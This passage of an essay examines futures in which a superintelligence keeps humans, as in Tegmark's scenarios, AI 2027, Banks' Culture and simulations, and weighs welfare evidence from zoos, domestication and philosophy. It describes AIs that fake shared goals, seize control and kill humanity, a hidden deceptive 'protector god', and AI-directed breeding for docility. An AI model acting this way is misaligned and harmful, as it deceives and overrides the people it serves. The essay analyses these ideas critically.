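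Bernal thought two things might prevent the split. Science needs a constant supply of clever recruits from the rest of the population, and scientists feel they are serving humanity. A superintelligence wouldn't need recruits, and it would feel loyal to humanity only if its training had somehow made it loyal.

Artificial environments are already common. Americans spend about nine-tenths of their time in buildings or vehicles, and Bernal regarded progress as the replacement of a chance environment by "a deliberately created one". But people design those buildings for each other, and can move out or knock them down. In a human zoo, a more powerful intelligence would design the environment and decide whether people could leave or demolish it.

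### Zookeepers, dictators and gods

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures, which Conn (2017) briefly summarizes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In three of them, a superintelligence manages people's lives.

In Tegmark's *zookeeper* scenario, an AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark compares its motive to ours for keeping pandas, and notes that people design zoos to please the visitors rather than the pandas. He expects the zookeeper to provide food, safety and enough variety to make humans interesting to watch. He also suggests that developers might build an AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. It might do exactly what they asked by confining those people somewhere with virtual reality and a supply of drugs, while it used the rest of the Earth for other things.

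Under the *benevolent dictator*, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In the book, it divides the Earth into sectors devoted to learning, art, religion, pleasure and so on, and people move between them as they like. Nobody may make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. The AI watches everyone and limits how many children they have.

The *protector god* makes people happier, but only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides well enough that many of them doubt it exists.

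The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, ran an online poll alongside the book. It asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and which of the twelve futures they preferred. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) presented the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. The sample is large, but anyone could take part, and those who did were probably much more interested in AI than most people, so we can't infer from the poll what the public wants. Even a better sample wouldn't fix a second problem, which is that Tegmark's page referred people to Conn's summaries, which include how the inhabitants feel. Hardly anyone would choose a future whose inhabitants lament their fate over one that most of its inhabitants like, whatever the living conditions in each.

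A later Future of Life Institute survey of American adults, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), found that two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. That is better evidence of how worried people are, but it doesn't show which life under an AI they would find least bad.

### Creatures that approve of everything

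Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published AI 2027, a forecast in the form of a story, in April 2025. In its "Race" ending, AIs that only pretend to share human goals take control. For about a year, people live in luxury on a generous basic income. Leaders only appear to lead, and most people enjoy astonishing new entertainment. In mid-2030, the AIs decide that humans are in their way and kill them with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

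By 2035 in one story, an AI has made human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in office-like places, reading about the AI's achievements and excitedly approving of them. The AI made them because their approval satisfies some of its drives. The story doesn't explain where those drives came from, but an AI that developers rewarded for pleasing people could end up wanting approval without caring about the people who give it.

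The humans are dead, so these creatures aren't kept humans. They illustrate Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that an AI that liked having people around might replace them with something it liked better. To the people living through it, the year of luxury would look just like life under a benevolent dictator. They couldn't tell from their comfort alone why the AI was keeping them comfortable, or for how long.

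### The Culture

The most attractive version comes from the novelist Iain M. Banks, whose fiction from 1987 to 2012 describes a galactic civilisation called the Culture. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) puts its population at some thirty trillion. Most of these people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that spin to provide gravity. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the Orbitals and the starships. The ships don't need human crews, and Banks describes the people aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

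The Culture has no money and relies on manners instead of laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment, and a drone follows them for life to make sure they don't kill again. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and every human or machine it affects can take part. People who dislike this can leave, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and its agents make sure they don't set themselves up as gods on a less advanced planet.

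The Minds also monitor every inhabitant to ensure contentment, according to The New Atlantis (2009). People can tell the Minds to stop listening, and they seem to comply, at least for a while.

Banks began his essay by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist. Its Minds are kind because he wrote them that way, so the novels aren't evidence that a real superintelligence would be kind. But they do show that people could be far weaker than their keepers and still have choices.

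### Simulated worlds

An AI could also house people in a simulation. They might keep their bodies while a computer supplied everything they saw and felt, or they might exist only as software, if software can be conscious. The Culture has games of the first kind, so absorbing that players can forget there is a real world.

The second kind would need the fewest resources, which is why Ryan Greenblatt thought an AI that cared only slightly about humans might choose it. It would also give the AI the most control. The AI could pause the inhabitants, copy them, erase a memory or restore everyone to an earlier state. If it ran them at a thousand times normal speed, a seventy-year life would take less than twenty-six days, so it could observe a whole generation's lives in a month, then change one thing and run them again.

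### Six ways in which they differ

| Design | Whose purpose does it serve? | Do people know? | Can they leave? | Who controls births? | Does anyone alter them? | Do they have a say in the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernal's zoo | The keepers' research | No | Not stated | Probably the keepers | Perhaps, to keep them docile | Only in appearance |
| Tegmark's zookeeper | The AI's curiosity | Yes | No | The AI | Not stated | No |
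| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | The people's welfare, as the AI judges it | Yes | Only from one sector to another | The AI sets limits | Not stated | Not in the rules that apply everywhere |
| Tegmark's protector god | The people's happiness | Many doubt it | Not stated | People, as far as they can tell | Not stated | Yes, as far as they can tell |
| AI 2027's creatures | The AI's wish for approval | Not stated | Presumably not | The AI | The AI designed them from scratch | No |
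| The Culture | Both the people's and the Minds' | Yes | Yes, but without its technology | Each person, guided by custom | Nearly all, before birth and later by choice | Yes, by voting |
| A simulated world | Whatever its operator wants | Only if the operator lets them | Only if the operator provides a way out | The operator | The operator can edit them | Only if the operator lets them |

Most of these designs keep people comfortable, so their purpose distinguishes them better than comfort does. It determines what happens when people's comfort conflicts with that purpose. A zookeeper that wanted to see interesting behaviour might arrange a food shortage, while a benevolent dictator would have no reason to.

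The protector god is the kindest AI on Tegmark's list, but also one of the most deceptive. It has to stay hidden because people would no longer feel in charge if they knew it was averting their wars and disasters. Bernal's keepers had a different reason to hide, since people who know they are in an experiment tend to behave differently. In both cases, people can't ask their keeper to let them go, or demand a vote on what it does, because they don't know they have one.

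The Culture does best on nearly every point, but its people depend on the Minds for all of it. A machine usually carries out the results of their votes. Banks writes that on starships even the most arrogant Minds at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. The guests couldn't do much if a Mind openly ignored them.

### Why leaving might be hard

If the AI's industry made the Earth's surface too hot, people could survive only in sealed habitats, which are difficult to run. Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare complex of airtight glasshouses in Arizona, contained farmland, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean. Eight people went in for two years in September 1991. During the first sixteen months, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%, which was like living at an altitude of roughly 4,000 metres. The managers had to pump in more oxygen.

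The soil was so rich that its microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The microbes also gave off carbon dioxide, whose buildup should have revealed the problem, but the building's concrete absorbed much of it. On Earth such an imbalance would hardly matter for a long time, because the atmosphere holds enough oxygen for everyone alive to breathe for more than 400,000 years. A small habitat has almost no reserve, so it has to recycle its air, water and nutrients continuously, and somebody has to notice quickly when one of these cycles goes wrong.

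A superintelligence would probably manage this far better than the builders of Biosphere 2 did, but the people inside would depend on it for air. Even if it let them leave, they would need another habitat and a way to reach it.

### One day and one generation

Imagine two women who don't have to work, one in the zookeeper's zoo and the other on one of the Culture's Orbitals. The first wakes up healthy in a pleasant town, eats a free breakfast and meets her friends by the river. She can walk as far as the boundary. In the afternoon she notices that the hills have moved slightly since last week. When she asks why, the AI either gives her a soothing answer or doesn't reply.

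The second wakes in a large house that she shares with several generations of relatives. An underground line takes her in a few minutes to a town hundreds of kilometres away, where she spends the morning building a boat for fun. She votes on a proposal to move some hills. In the evening she uses the drug glands that most people in the Culture have in their brains to produce whatever mood she wants, without after-effects. If she gets bored with the Orbital, she can catch a ship to another one.

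The two women might feel much the same on many days, and the first might never go near the boundary, but their lives differ much more over a generation.

The zookeeper has to decide how many children its humans have, and with whom. Human zoo managers already do this for many endangered animals. They record each animal's ancestry, pair animals that have few relatives in the population, and give contraceptives to others. A common aim is to preserve 90% of a population's genetic diversity for a hundred years. In a simple model, the share that remains after *t* generations is

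(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*

where *N* is the number of breeding individuals. If human generations last 25 years, a thousand years is 40 generations, and about 190 breeding people would be enough to keep 90% of the diversity for that long. A zookeeper that wanted to preserve the human species as we preserve pandas might therefore keep a village rather than a billion people. It would tell most of them whom to have children with.

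In the Culture, each person by custom gives birth to one child. People can change sex over about a year, so both members of a couple can bear a child, giving them two. That would hold the population steady, but in practice it grows slowly, and an Orbital can add land as the population grows. People usually live for 350 to 400 years, and nobody assigns them a partner. People do alter their descendants' genes a great deal, for example to let them switch off pain, but some prefer to stay closer to the original human form.

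### What breeding could do to people

When Neil deGrasse Tyson told Elon Musk that machines would breed the docile humans, he was describing domestication, in which keepers choose which animals breed. If they always pick the calmest, each generation tends to be calmer than the last. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) explains why this might change bodies too. Hormones and brain chemistry influence how fearful an animal is, so breeding tame animals also selects for different hormones, which affect how the body develops.

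Lyudmila Trut spent decades on the best-known test of this idea. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began it in Siberia in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021), the researchers bred only from foxes that were friendly to a human experimenter, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation. They kept an unselected group for comparison.

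Within eight to ten generations, many of the selected foxes whined and wagged their tails when people came near. Trut called the tamest foxes the elite. According to her account in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, they made up 2% of the selected foxes in the sixth generation and about 70% by 2017. By the fifteenth generation, the selected foxes' stress hormones had fallen by about half. To check that the pups weren't just learning from their mothers, Trut transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive females. The pups mostly behaved like their genetic mothers.

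The popular claim that floppy ears, curly tails and white patches appeared as by-products of tameness is doubtful. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had raised them in captivity since the 1880s. Photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes there, and some of the Canadian foxes already had white patches and floppy ears. These features also stayed uncommon in the experiment. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the others, and curled tails in 9% and 1%.

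The continuing dispute is mostly about physical traits. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that Lord and colleagues set too strict a test for domestication traits. *The domestication of the larynx* points to a similar experiment with rats, which also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a different cause for the shared traits. But Lord and colleagues accept that the foxes' behaviour changed and that the change is heritable. They think it happened so fast because the founding population already varied in friendliness. Humans vary a great deal in docility, so a keeper of humans would have the same advantage.

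Kistner and colleagues measured 73 fox skulls and found that those of the tame foxes differed very little from those of the unselected farm foxes. Wild foxes had braincases about 7% larger for their size than either group. The smaller braincases therefore probably arose before or apart from Belyaev's selection, perhaps because fur farmers were breeding for other things, or by chance in a small population. A keeper of humans could likewise change them without trying to make them tame.

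A standard equation gives a rough idea of how fast deliberate selection might work on people:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents are from the average, *h*² is the share of that difference their children inherit, and *R* is how far the children's average moves. Suppose docility follows a bell curve and *h*² is 0.3, which is plausible for a human personality trait. If the keeper selected parents as strictly as Belyaev did, they would be about 1.7 standard deviations more docile than average, so their children would be about 0.5 standard deviations more docile. After three generations, or 75 years, the average person would be more docile than about 94% of people today.

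A much gentler keeper might let everyone have children except the least docile tenth. Average docility would rise by only about 0.06 standard deviations per generation, which nobody would notice. But after ten generations, or 250 years, the average person would be more docile than about 72% of people today. An AI that could edit embryos could make the same change sooner.

If discontent is partly heritable, people could also gradually become easier to please without anyone planning it. A benevolent dictator might limit births and give permits first to people who have never broken a rule. Or it might let everyone choose whether to have children, and the people who hate living there might decide not to. Letting people leave would have a similar effect, because the most discontented would go.

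This is a particular problem if the AI's goal is to give people what they want, because changing people to suit their environment might take fewer resources than changing the environment to suit them. The creatures in AI 2027 are an extreme case, since nothing the AI does could disappoint them. A note to the story calls their makers "conditioners", a word from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which warned of people able to give later generations whatever shape they pleased. Lewis thought these human conditioners would use education as well as breeding, and an AI could do the same. Even if it left all decisions about births to the inhabitants, their children would still learn about the world from whatever schools and news it allowed.

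## Would the people living in it live well?

If a keeper had bred or taught people to like their surroundings, they would answer cheerfully when it asked how they were. Whether they were actually living well depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about that.

### Pleasure, desire and a list

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and they count quiet pleasures like reading. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that people actually get what they want. If a man wants his wife to be faithful and she is secretly having an affair, his desire is unsatisfied, however happy he feels. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list usually includes knowledge, achievement and friendship.

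Two human zoos could both keep people healthy, well fed and sociable. In the open one, everybody knows that an AI is in charge and that they can't overrule it. In the hidden one, which resembles the world of Tegmark's protector god, people believe they govern themselves. A woman in the hidden zoo might spend thirty years as a diplomat and be proud of having prevented a war, when the AI would never have let it happen.

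A hedonist would say the diplomat has lived well, perhaps better than she would have in the open zoo, where she would have known that diplomacy was a pastime. A desire theorist would disagree, because the diplomat wanted to prevent a war and didn't. On the list theory, her life is worse because she is wrong about her life's work and has achieved less than she thinks, but her friendships are as real as anyone's.

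In the open zoo she might have learned to play the cello beautifully instead, which is an achievement even if humans don't run the world. She might also have been sad that people no longer governed themselves. So hedonism favours deceiving people whenever the truth would upset them, while the other two theories mostly favour honesty. But none of the three implies that life in the open zoo must be bad, since someone with good health, close friends and an absorbing hobby has a lot of what each theory values.

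### Would people choose a pleasant illusion?

Robert Nozick designed a thought experiment in 1974 to show that pleasure isn't all we care about. In it, scientists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside this "experience machine", you won't know you are in it. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

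Felipe De Brigard suspected another reason for refusing, that people prefer whatever life they already have. In 2010 he told students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake, and could either leave or stay. If Nozick was right, nearly all of them should have left. Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the effect of this preference by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life and most of his happiest moments in a machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with pills.

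| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life is different, with no details | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay; in real life you are a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay; in real life you are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Weijers | Enter the machine, as in Nozick's story | 16% |
| Weijers | The machine, for the stranger | 55% |
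| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that improves how you function | 89% |

These results make Nozick's case weaker than it looked for decades, because much of the resistance to the machine seems to come from a dislike of change or of being in a tank. But if people cared only about experience, nearly everyone should have chosen the machine for the stranger, and 45% didn't. Some of them may not have accepted the scenario as described. Weijers found that some people who refused Nozick's original offer gave reasons Nozick had ruled out, such as that the machine might break down. The surveys are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they fit the view that most people give reality some weight and will trade it for enough happiness.

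A human zoo is also much less extreme than a tank, since the people in it would have real bodies and real friends. De Brigard's results suggest that we couldn't reliably test such a place by telling the inhabitants the truth and asking if they want to leave. Many would stay because it was home, so their choice would be weak evidence that it was good for them. Our own reluctance to move in is also weak evidence that living there would be bad for us.

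### Wanting only what the keeper provides

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in 1983 to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people adjust to fit what they can get, without choosing to or noticing. The economist Amartya Sen found an example in a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Widows in Bengal were among the worst-off people in the country. Sen thought they had learned to expect so little that they no longer saw their poor health as a reason to complain.

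This is most awkward for desire theorists. Someone who has six of the ten things she wants has 60% of her desires satisfied. A keeper could raise that to 100% by giving her the other four, or by getting her to stop wanting them. Hedonists have a similar difficulty, because their theory implies that AI 2027's office creatures would have wonderful lives if they were conscious and enjoyed approving of things all day. The list theory avoids both problems, but somebody has to write the list, and a keeper might write one that suited its own interests.

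Adapting isn't always bad. People who lose the use of their legs often find new things to enjoy and end up happier than others expect, and it would be insulting to tell them they are wrong. One way to tell good adaptation from bad is to ask whether a person would keep her preference if she knew how she had formed it and had tried the alternative. A woman born in a human zoo might say she doesn't want to see the ocean. If she then lived beside it for a year and still preferred her town, we should believe her. But a keeper that could edit her mind could also make her pass the test.

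### The argument from dogs

Optimists can reply that we should compare the human zoo with how people live now. Nearly five million children a year die before they are five, mostly from causes a competent keeper could prevent. Hundreds of millions of people are hungry, and many more work at jobs they would quit if they could afford to. Hardly anyone has a say in the direction of history, and a voter in a large democracy has almost no chance of deciding an election. On this view, most people have no such control to lose, and a kind keeper would give them health, safety and time with people they love.

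A post that went viral in 2026 uses dogs to make this case. Huxiu's Chinese article *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* ("Is AI Domesticating Humans the Next Episode After Humans Domesticating Dogs?", 2026) quotes the post in translation. According to the post, dogs stumbled on their equivalent of superintelligence some twenty thousand years ago. They live among marvels they can't understand, and beings whose thoughts they can't follow take care of all their needs. There are now about a billion dogs, most of them fairly happy, and almost none has to work.

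Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) suggested that dogs are the ones manipulating us. They evolved to make humans fond of them, and they get toys, clothes and advanced surgery in return. The example of dogs does show that an animal can flourish without understanding or controlling the world it lives in, since many pet dogs plainly enjoy their lives under owners far cleverer than they are.

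Most dogs aren't pets, though. About three-quarters of them roam streets and villages without an owner who looks after them closely. Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 pups on the streets of West Bengal and found that only 19% survived to breeding age. People contributed to 63% of the deaths. A large population doesn't show that a species is doing well either, since there are more than twenty billion chickens and few people would choose to live as they do.

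Pet dogs have also lost a great deal. Owners have neutered about four in five pet dogs in the United States, and breeders choose mates for most of the rest. Breeders have given bulldogs such large heads and narrow hips that vets deliver more than 80% of their litters by Caesarean section. Pet dogs go out when someone opens the door, usually on a lead. American shelters killed roughly 330,000 dogs in 2024, many of them healthy but unwanted. Even the spending on dogs follows their owners' tastes, and dogs might prefer meat snacks to some of what their owners buy them (Marginal Revolution).

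Another weakness of the comparison is that dogs enjoy living with us partly because we bred them to over thousands of years. A wolf would be miserable in a flat. The first people in a human zoo would be in the wolf's position, and if their descendants liked it better, that might only be because the keeper had changed them.

Huxiu adds that people treat pigs much worse than dogs even though pigs are clever. In experiments by the psychologists Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian, people who were told that an animal was about to be slaughtered rated its intelligence and feelings lower than did people who were told it would go on living on the farm. An AI may not share this bias, but the bias is a reason not to rely on a keeper's report of how its animals feel.

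### What zoos have learned

Zoo animals are a better comparison than dogs in one respect, because most belong to species that nobody has bred to enjoy captivity.

Zoo mammals tend to live longer than their wild relatives. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues compared zoo records with field studies for 59 mammal species in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (2016). They measured the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. That age was higher in zoos for 84% of species, including every carnivore. Species that breed early and usually die young gained most, because zoos protect them from predators, hunger and disease. Species that breed late and have few young gained little, and some did slightly worse.

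Humans breed late and have few young. If people followed the same pattern, a keeper would add many years to lives in places where malaria and dirty water kill children, and far fewer in Switzerland. (A superintelligence might slow ageing itself, which no zoo can do.)

Elephants are the best-known species that did badly in zoos. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 females in European zoos with 1,089 in Amboseli National Park in Kenya and 2,905 working in Myanmar's logging industry. African females born in zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years, although the sample was too small to put an upper limit on the estimate. The median in Amboseli was 56 years excluding deaths caused by humans and 35.9 years including them. Captive-born Asian females had a median lifespan of 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 years in the logging camps.

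Asian elephants born in zoos died earlier as adults than those caught in the wild, who had typically arrived at about three and a half years old, so something must have gone wrong before birth or in infancy. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo raised its risk of death for four years. Clubb and colleagues suspected that stress, obesity or both shortened zoo elephants' lives. A longer version of the study, *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, reports that zoo-born Asian calves were heavier and fatter than calves in the camps, and that zoo females stopped breeding early.

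Zoos have improved since then. ZSL (2026), the society that runs London Zoo, announced a study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants that compared 1960–1992 with 1992–2024. Life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males, and survival now matches or exceeds that of the elephants in Amboseli and Myanmar. Species360's *ZIMS in Research* links the gains to larger enclosures, better vets, soft sand floors that are easier on the joints, and more natural herds.

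The campaigner Chris Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, objects that the new study compares zoo elephants with wild ones that people spear and shoot. He has a point, since including killings by people lowered the median lifespan in Amboseli by twenty years. He also notes that Asian infants of both sexes and female African infants still survive less often in zoos than in the comparison groups.

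Whether kept humans live well also depends on whose lives we compare theirs with. If we compare them with people today, the keeper gets credit for curing cancer. But people who had superintelligent tools and still governed themselves might have cured it too, and comparing kept humans with them is fairer if such a future was ever possible.

Living longer is also different from living well, as polar bears show. According to *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, they have consistently had a higher life expectancy in zoos than in the wild. Yet when Clubb and Mason compared how well carnivores cope with captivity in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores* (2003), polar bears did worst. The Associated Press reported in *Roving animals don't thrive in zoos, study finds* (2003) that they spent 25% of their time pacing and lost 65%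 of their infants. A typical enclosure was a millionth the size of their natural range.

Carnivores that naturally move from one part of their range to another tend to do worse in captivity. In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, Bandeli, Mellor, Mason and colleagues (2023) divided the distance each species travels in a day by the distance around its yearly range. A red fox scores 1.17 because it covers its whole range all the time. A wolf scores 0.08 because it uses one part of its range for a while and then moves on. Low scores predicted more pacing and more deaths among the young. Clubb and Mason had concluded twenty years earlier that carnivores with large ranges do badly, but range size had no reliable effect once the new study accounted for these scores. How far a species walks each day and how much it hunts didn't matter either.

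Giant pandas, Tegmark's example of animals we keep because we like them, score only 0.04. They have small ranges but keep moving between sites as the bamboo changes. Bandeli and colleagues therefore suggest giving such animals choices about where to live, new things to explore and problems to solve, instead of just more space. Nobody has tested which of these works best. Findings about bears may not apply to people, but our foraging ancestors also moved camp several times a year. A much smaller place where people could decide when to leave might suit them better than a human zoo the size of France.

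### Control in a nursing home

The best-known evidence on how having control affects people comes from a nursing home in Connecticut. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that some residents were frail partly because they lived in what *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) calls a "virtually decision-free environment". They chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On one floor, the administrator told residents how much they could decide for themselves, and let each choose a plant to look after and an evening to see a film. On the other, the administrator said that the staff were responsible for making residents happy. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff told residents which evening to see the film.

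Three weeks later, 93% of the first group were rated as improved overall, and 71% of the second as worse. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. Rodin and Langer reported this as a clear difference, but in 1978 they published a correction of a mistake in their statistics. By the correct calculation, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twelve if the talk had no effect.

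A more basic weakness is that only two floors took part, so a kinder nurse or a flu outbreak on one of them could have produced the whole result. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* also records data for just 45 residents and says 51% did not respond. A later study, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, used similar messages with 14 residents in each group, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

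The psychologist Richard Schulz ran a better-designed experiment, also in 1976, in which he individually assigned 40 residents to four groups. Students visited three of the groups. One chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, another only knew the times in advance, and the third got visits without warning. The first two groups did equally well, and better than the third group and the residents who had no visits. So knowing when visits would happen was as good as controlling them. This is encouraging for a human zoo, since a keeper could easily be predictable.

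In a follow-up after the visits ended, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that the two groups that had benefited then declined, while the others stayed about the same. Giving people control and then taking it away may be worse than never giving it. Kept humans would have only as much control as the AI allowed, and the AI could later take it away.

### When nothing needs doing

Even people who could choose how to spend their days might find nothing worth doing. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom describes a "solved world" in which technology does everything better than people can. People would lose paid work, and many other activities could lose their purpose too. Shopping has little point if software is better than you at picking what you would like. The same goes for exercise if a pill keeps you fit, and for much of bringing up children if a robot does it better.

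Bostrom doesn't think such a life has to be empty. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and enjoy beauty, company and activities for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with her own swing and clubs, so a machine can't do it for her. Other purposes, like keeping a promise to a friend, would remain because it matters who carries them out.

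Teslo is unconvinced by optimistic futures of this kind. She finds few satisfying answers to how people would stay useful to one another, and thinks even relationships look uncertain. Keeping a promise to a friend gives you a purpose only while your friend still wants your company, and an AI might be funnier and more patient. The philosopher Bernard Suits defended games as the ideal way to spend one's life, but he had a related doubt. At the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagines a utopia where people have only games to play. He fears most of them would find this unbearable and would try to persuade themselves that the houses they build by hand are better than machine-made ones.

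We have some evidence about people with too little to do. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929–30, most families lost their income. The sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had more free time. But they were also poor and worried. Swedish lottery winners are a closer comparison to kept humans because they had money. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found in 2020 that people who had won large sums were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players 5 to 22 years after winning. However, most winners kept working, and they lived among people who needed them. Nobody has studied a society in which no one is needed, so we don't know whether Teslo's worry is justified.

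### A keeper that understood people

Zoos failed elephants largely because keepers didn't know what elephants needed, and the elephants couldn't tell them. People could tell a superintelligence what was wrong, and it might know before they did. It could give each person the mix of challenge, rest, risk and safety that suited them. We therefore can't judge from zoos and nursing homes how good life under such a keeper could be.

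Zoos are also a poor guide to how bad it could be. Most zookeepers want their animals to do well, and when zoos fall short, campaigners like Lewis, inspectors and the paying public put pressure on them. An AI that had taken over would face no such outside pressure. It might understand people perfectly and still want something from them that made them miserable, just as a breeder who selects bulldogs for their looks may know exactly why the dogs struggle to breathe.

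A keeper that understood people that well could also give them a feeling of control without real control. Langer and Rodin's residents may have become more alert because they could look after a plant and choose a film night. An AI could offer thousands of such choices and still make every important decision itself. If the inhabitants then lived long, cheerful lives, hedonists would say that they were living well. For desire theorists, the answer would depend on whether the inhabitants had wanted real control, and for list theorists, on whether they knew who was making the decisions. More data on lifespans, pacing or alertness couldn't settle the disagreement, because all three sides could accept the data.

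## Would it wrong people to lose control, even if they lived well or had agreed to it?

Someone can live well and still have been wronged. Suppose a man secretly persuades a court that his rich sister can't manage her own affairs, takes charge of them, and manages them brilliantly. She grows richer and notices nothing. If she found out, she would have every right to be angry, and he couldn't answer her by pointing out that she was richer. Humans living comfortably under a superintelligence might have the same complaint.

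### Why a kind master is still a master

Robert Sparrow (2023), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, turns this complaint into an argument in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He starts from Marvin Minsky's reported remark that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Most people who take that prospect seriously try to work out how to make an AI that stays friendly. Sparrow thinks a friendly AI would not address the main problem.

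He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. On this theory, a slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit therefore rejects the common view that you are free as long as nobody stops you doing what you want. In his terms, the master *dominates* the slave. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A tax inspector interferes with people but needn't dominate them, since the law limits what she can take and voters can change the law.

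A superintelligence in control could interfere with any human choice, and nobody could force it to take account of what people wanted. It would therefore dominate them on Pettit's definition, even if it never interfered. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." Kindness wouldn't prevent domination, because domination depends on what the AI is able to choose, whatever it actually chooses.

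He adds what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans ruled by an AI would have good reason to flatter it, and would find it hard to plan their lives while guessing how it might react. But the test works only if people have an accurate sense of where they stand, so people who didn't know that an AI ruled them, or whose keeper had bred them to be docile, would pass it easily.

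Sparrow goes further and says that such an AI would make us its slaves. The case of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, suggests that this is too strong. The islanders have driven away nearly every visitor, and India forbids anyone to approach. India could land soldiers there tomorrow, and the islanders could not stop it. By Pettit's definition India dominates them, but they hunt, marry and settle their own disputes as they please, and it would be odd to call them slaves. Sparrow could answer that courts, journalists and campaigners restrain the Indian government on the islanders' behalf, and that nobody would restrain a superintelligence. That is a real difference, but it still seems much worse to live under a keeper that decides who may have children than under one that only deflects asteroids, although both would have the same power.

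### Could anything hold it in check?

Sparrow accepts that it would be fine for an AI to carry out people's decisions if it were really a tool. But he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if the government must justify itself to its citizens and they can stop it when it fails to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. If the AI also ran the police, people would have little power to enforce a law that forbade it to ration births.

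The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected to Pettit in 2017 that enough of your fellow citizens, acting together, could always enslave you, whatever the constitution says. So if the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Pettit's defenders can reply that a scattered crowd isn't an agent that could decide to do this. A superintelligence would be such an agent, so Simpson's objection doesn't show that people could be free under its power. But his point does highlight that people are protected now because a tyrant needs many separate people to cooperate.

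Several AIs might protect people in a similar way. Suppose any use of force needs the agreement of five AIs, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to turn on humans. If they are independent, the chance that all five are willing is one in 100,000. If they are copies of the same model, they will probably agree about everything, and the chance is close to 10%. Sparrow would say, correctly, that people who had to rely on this arrangement were still at the mercy of the five, but they would be much safer if the AIs were independent.

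Another possible check is the AI's own values. Sparrow considers an AI that comes into existence wanting to serve humanity and never wants to change. He argues that people would still depend on its wishes, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks only an AI that was unable even to want to act against us would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. Fixed values are also risky because the AI's idea of our interests might stay the same while ours changed. For example, American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so an AI whose idea of human health was fixed in 1950 might still be trying to cure it.

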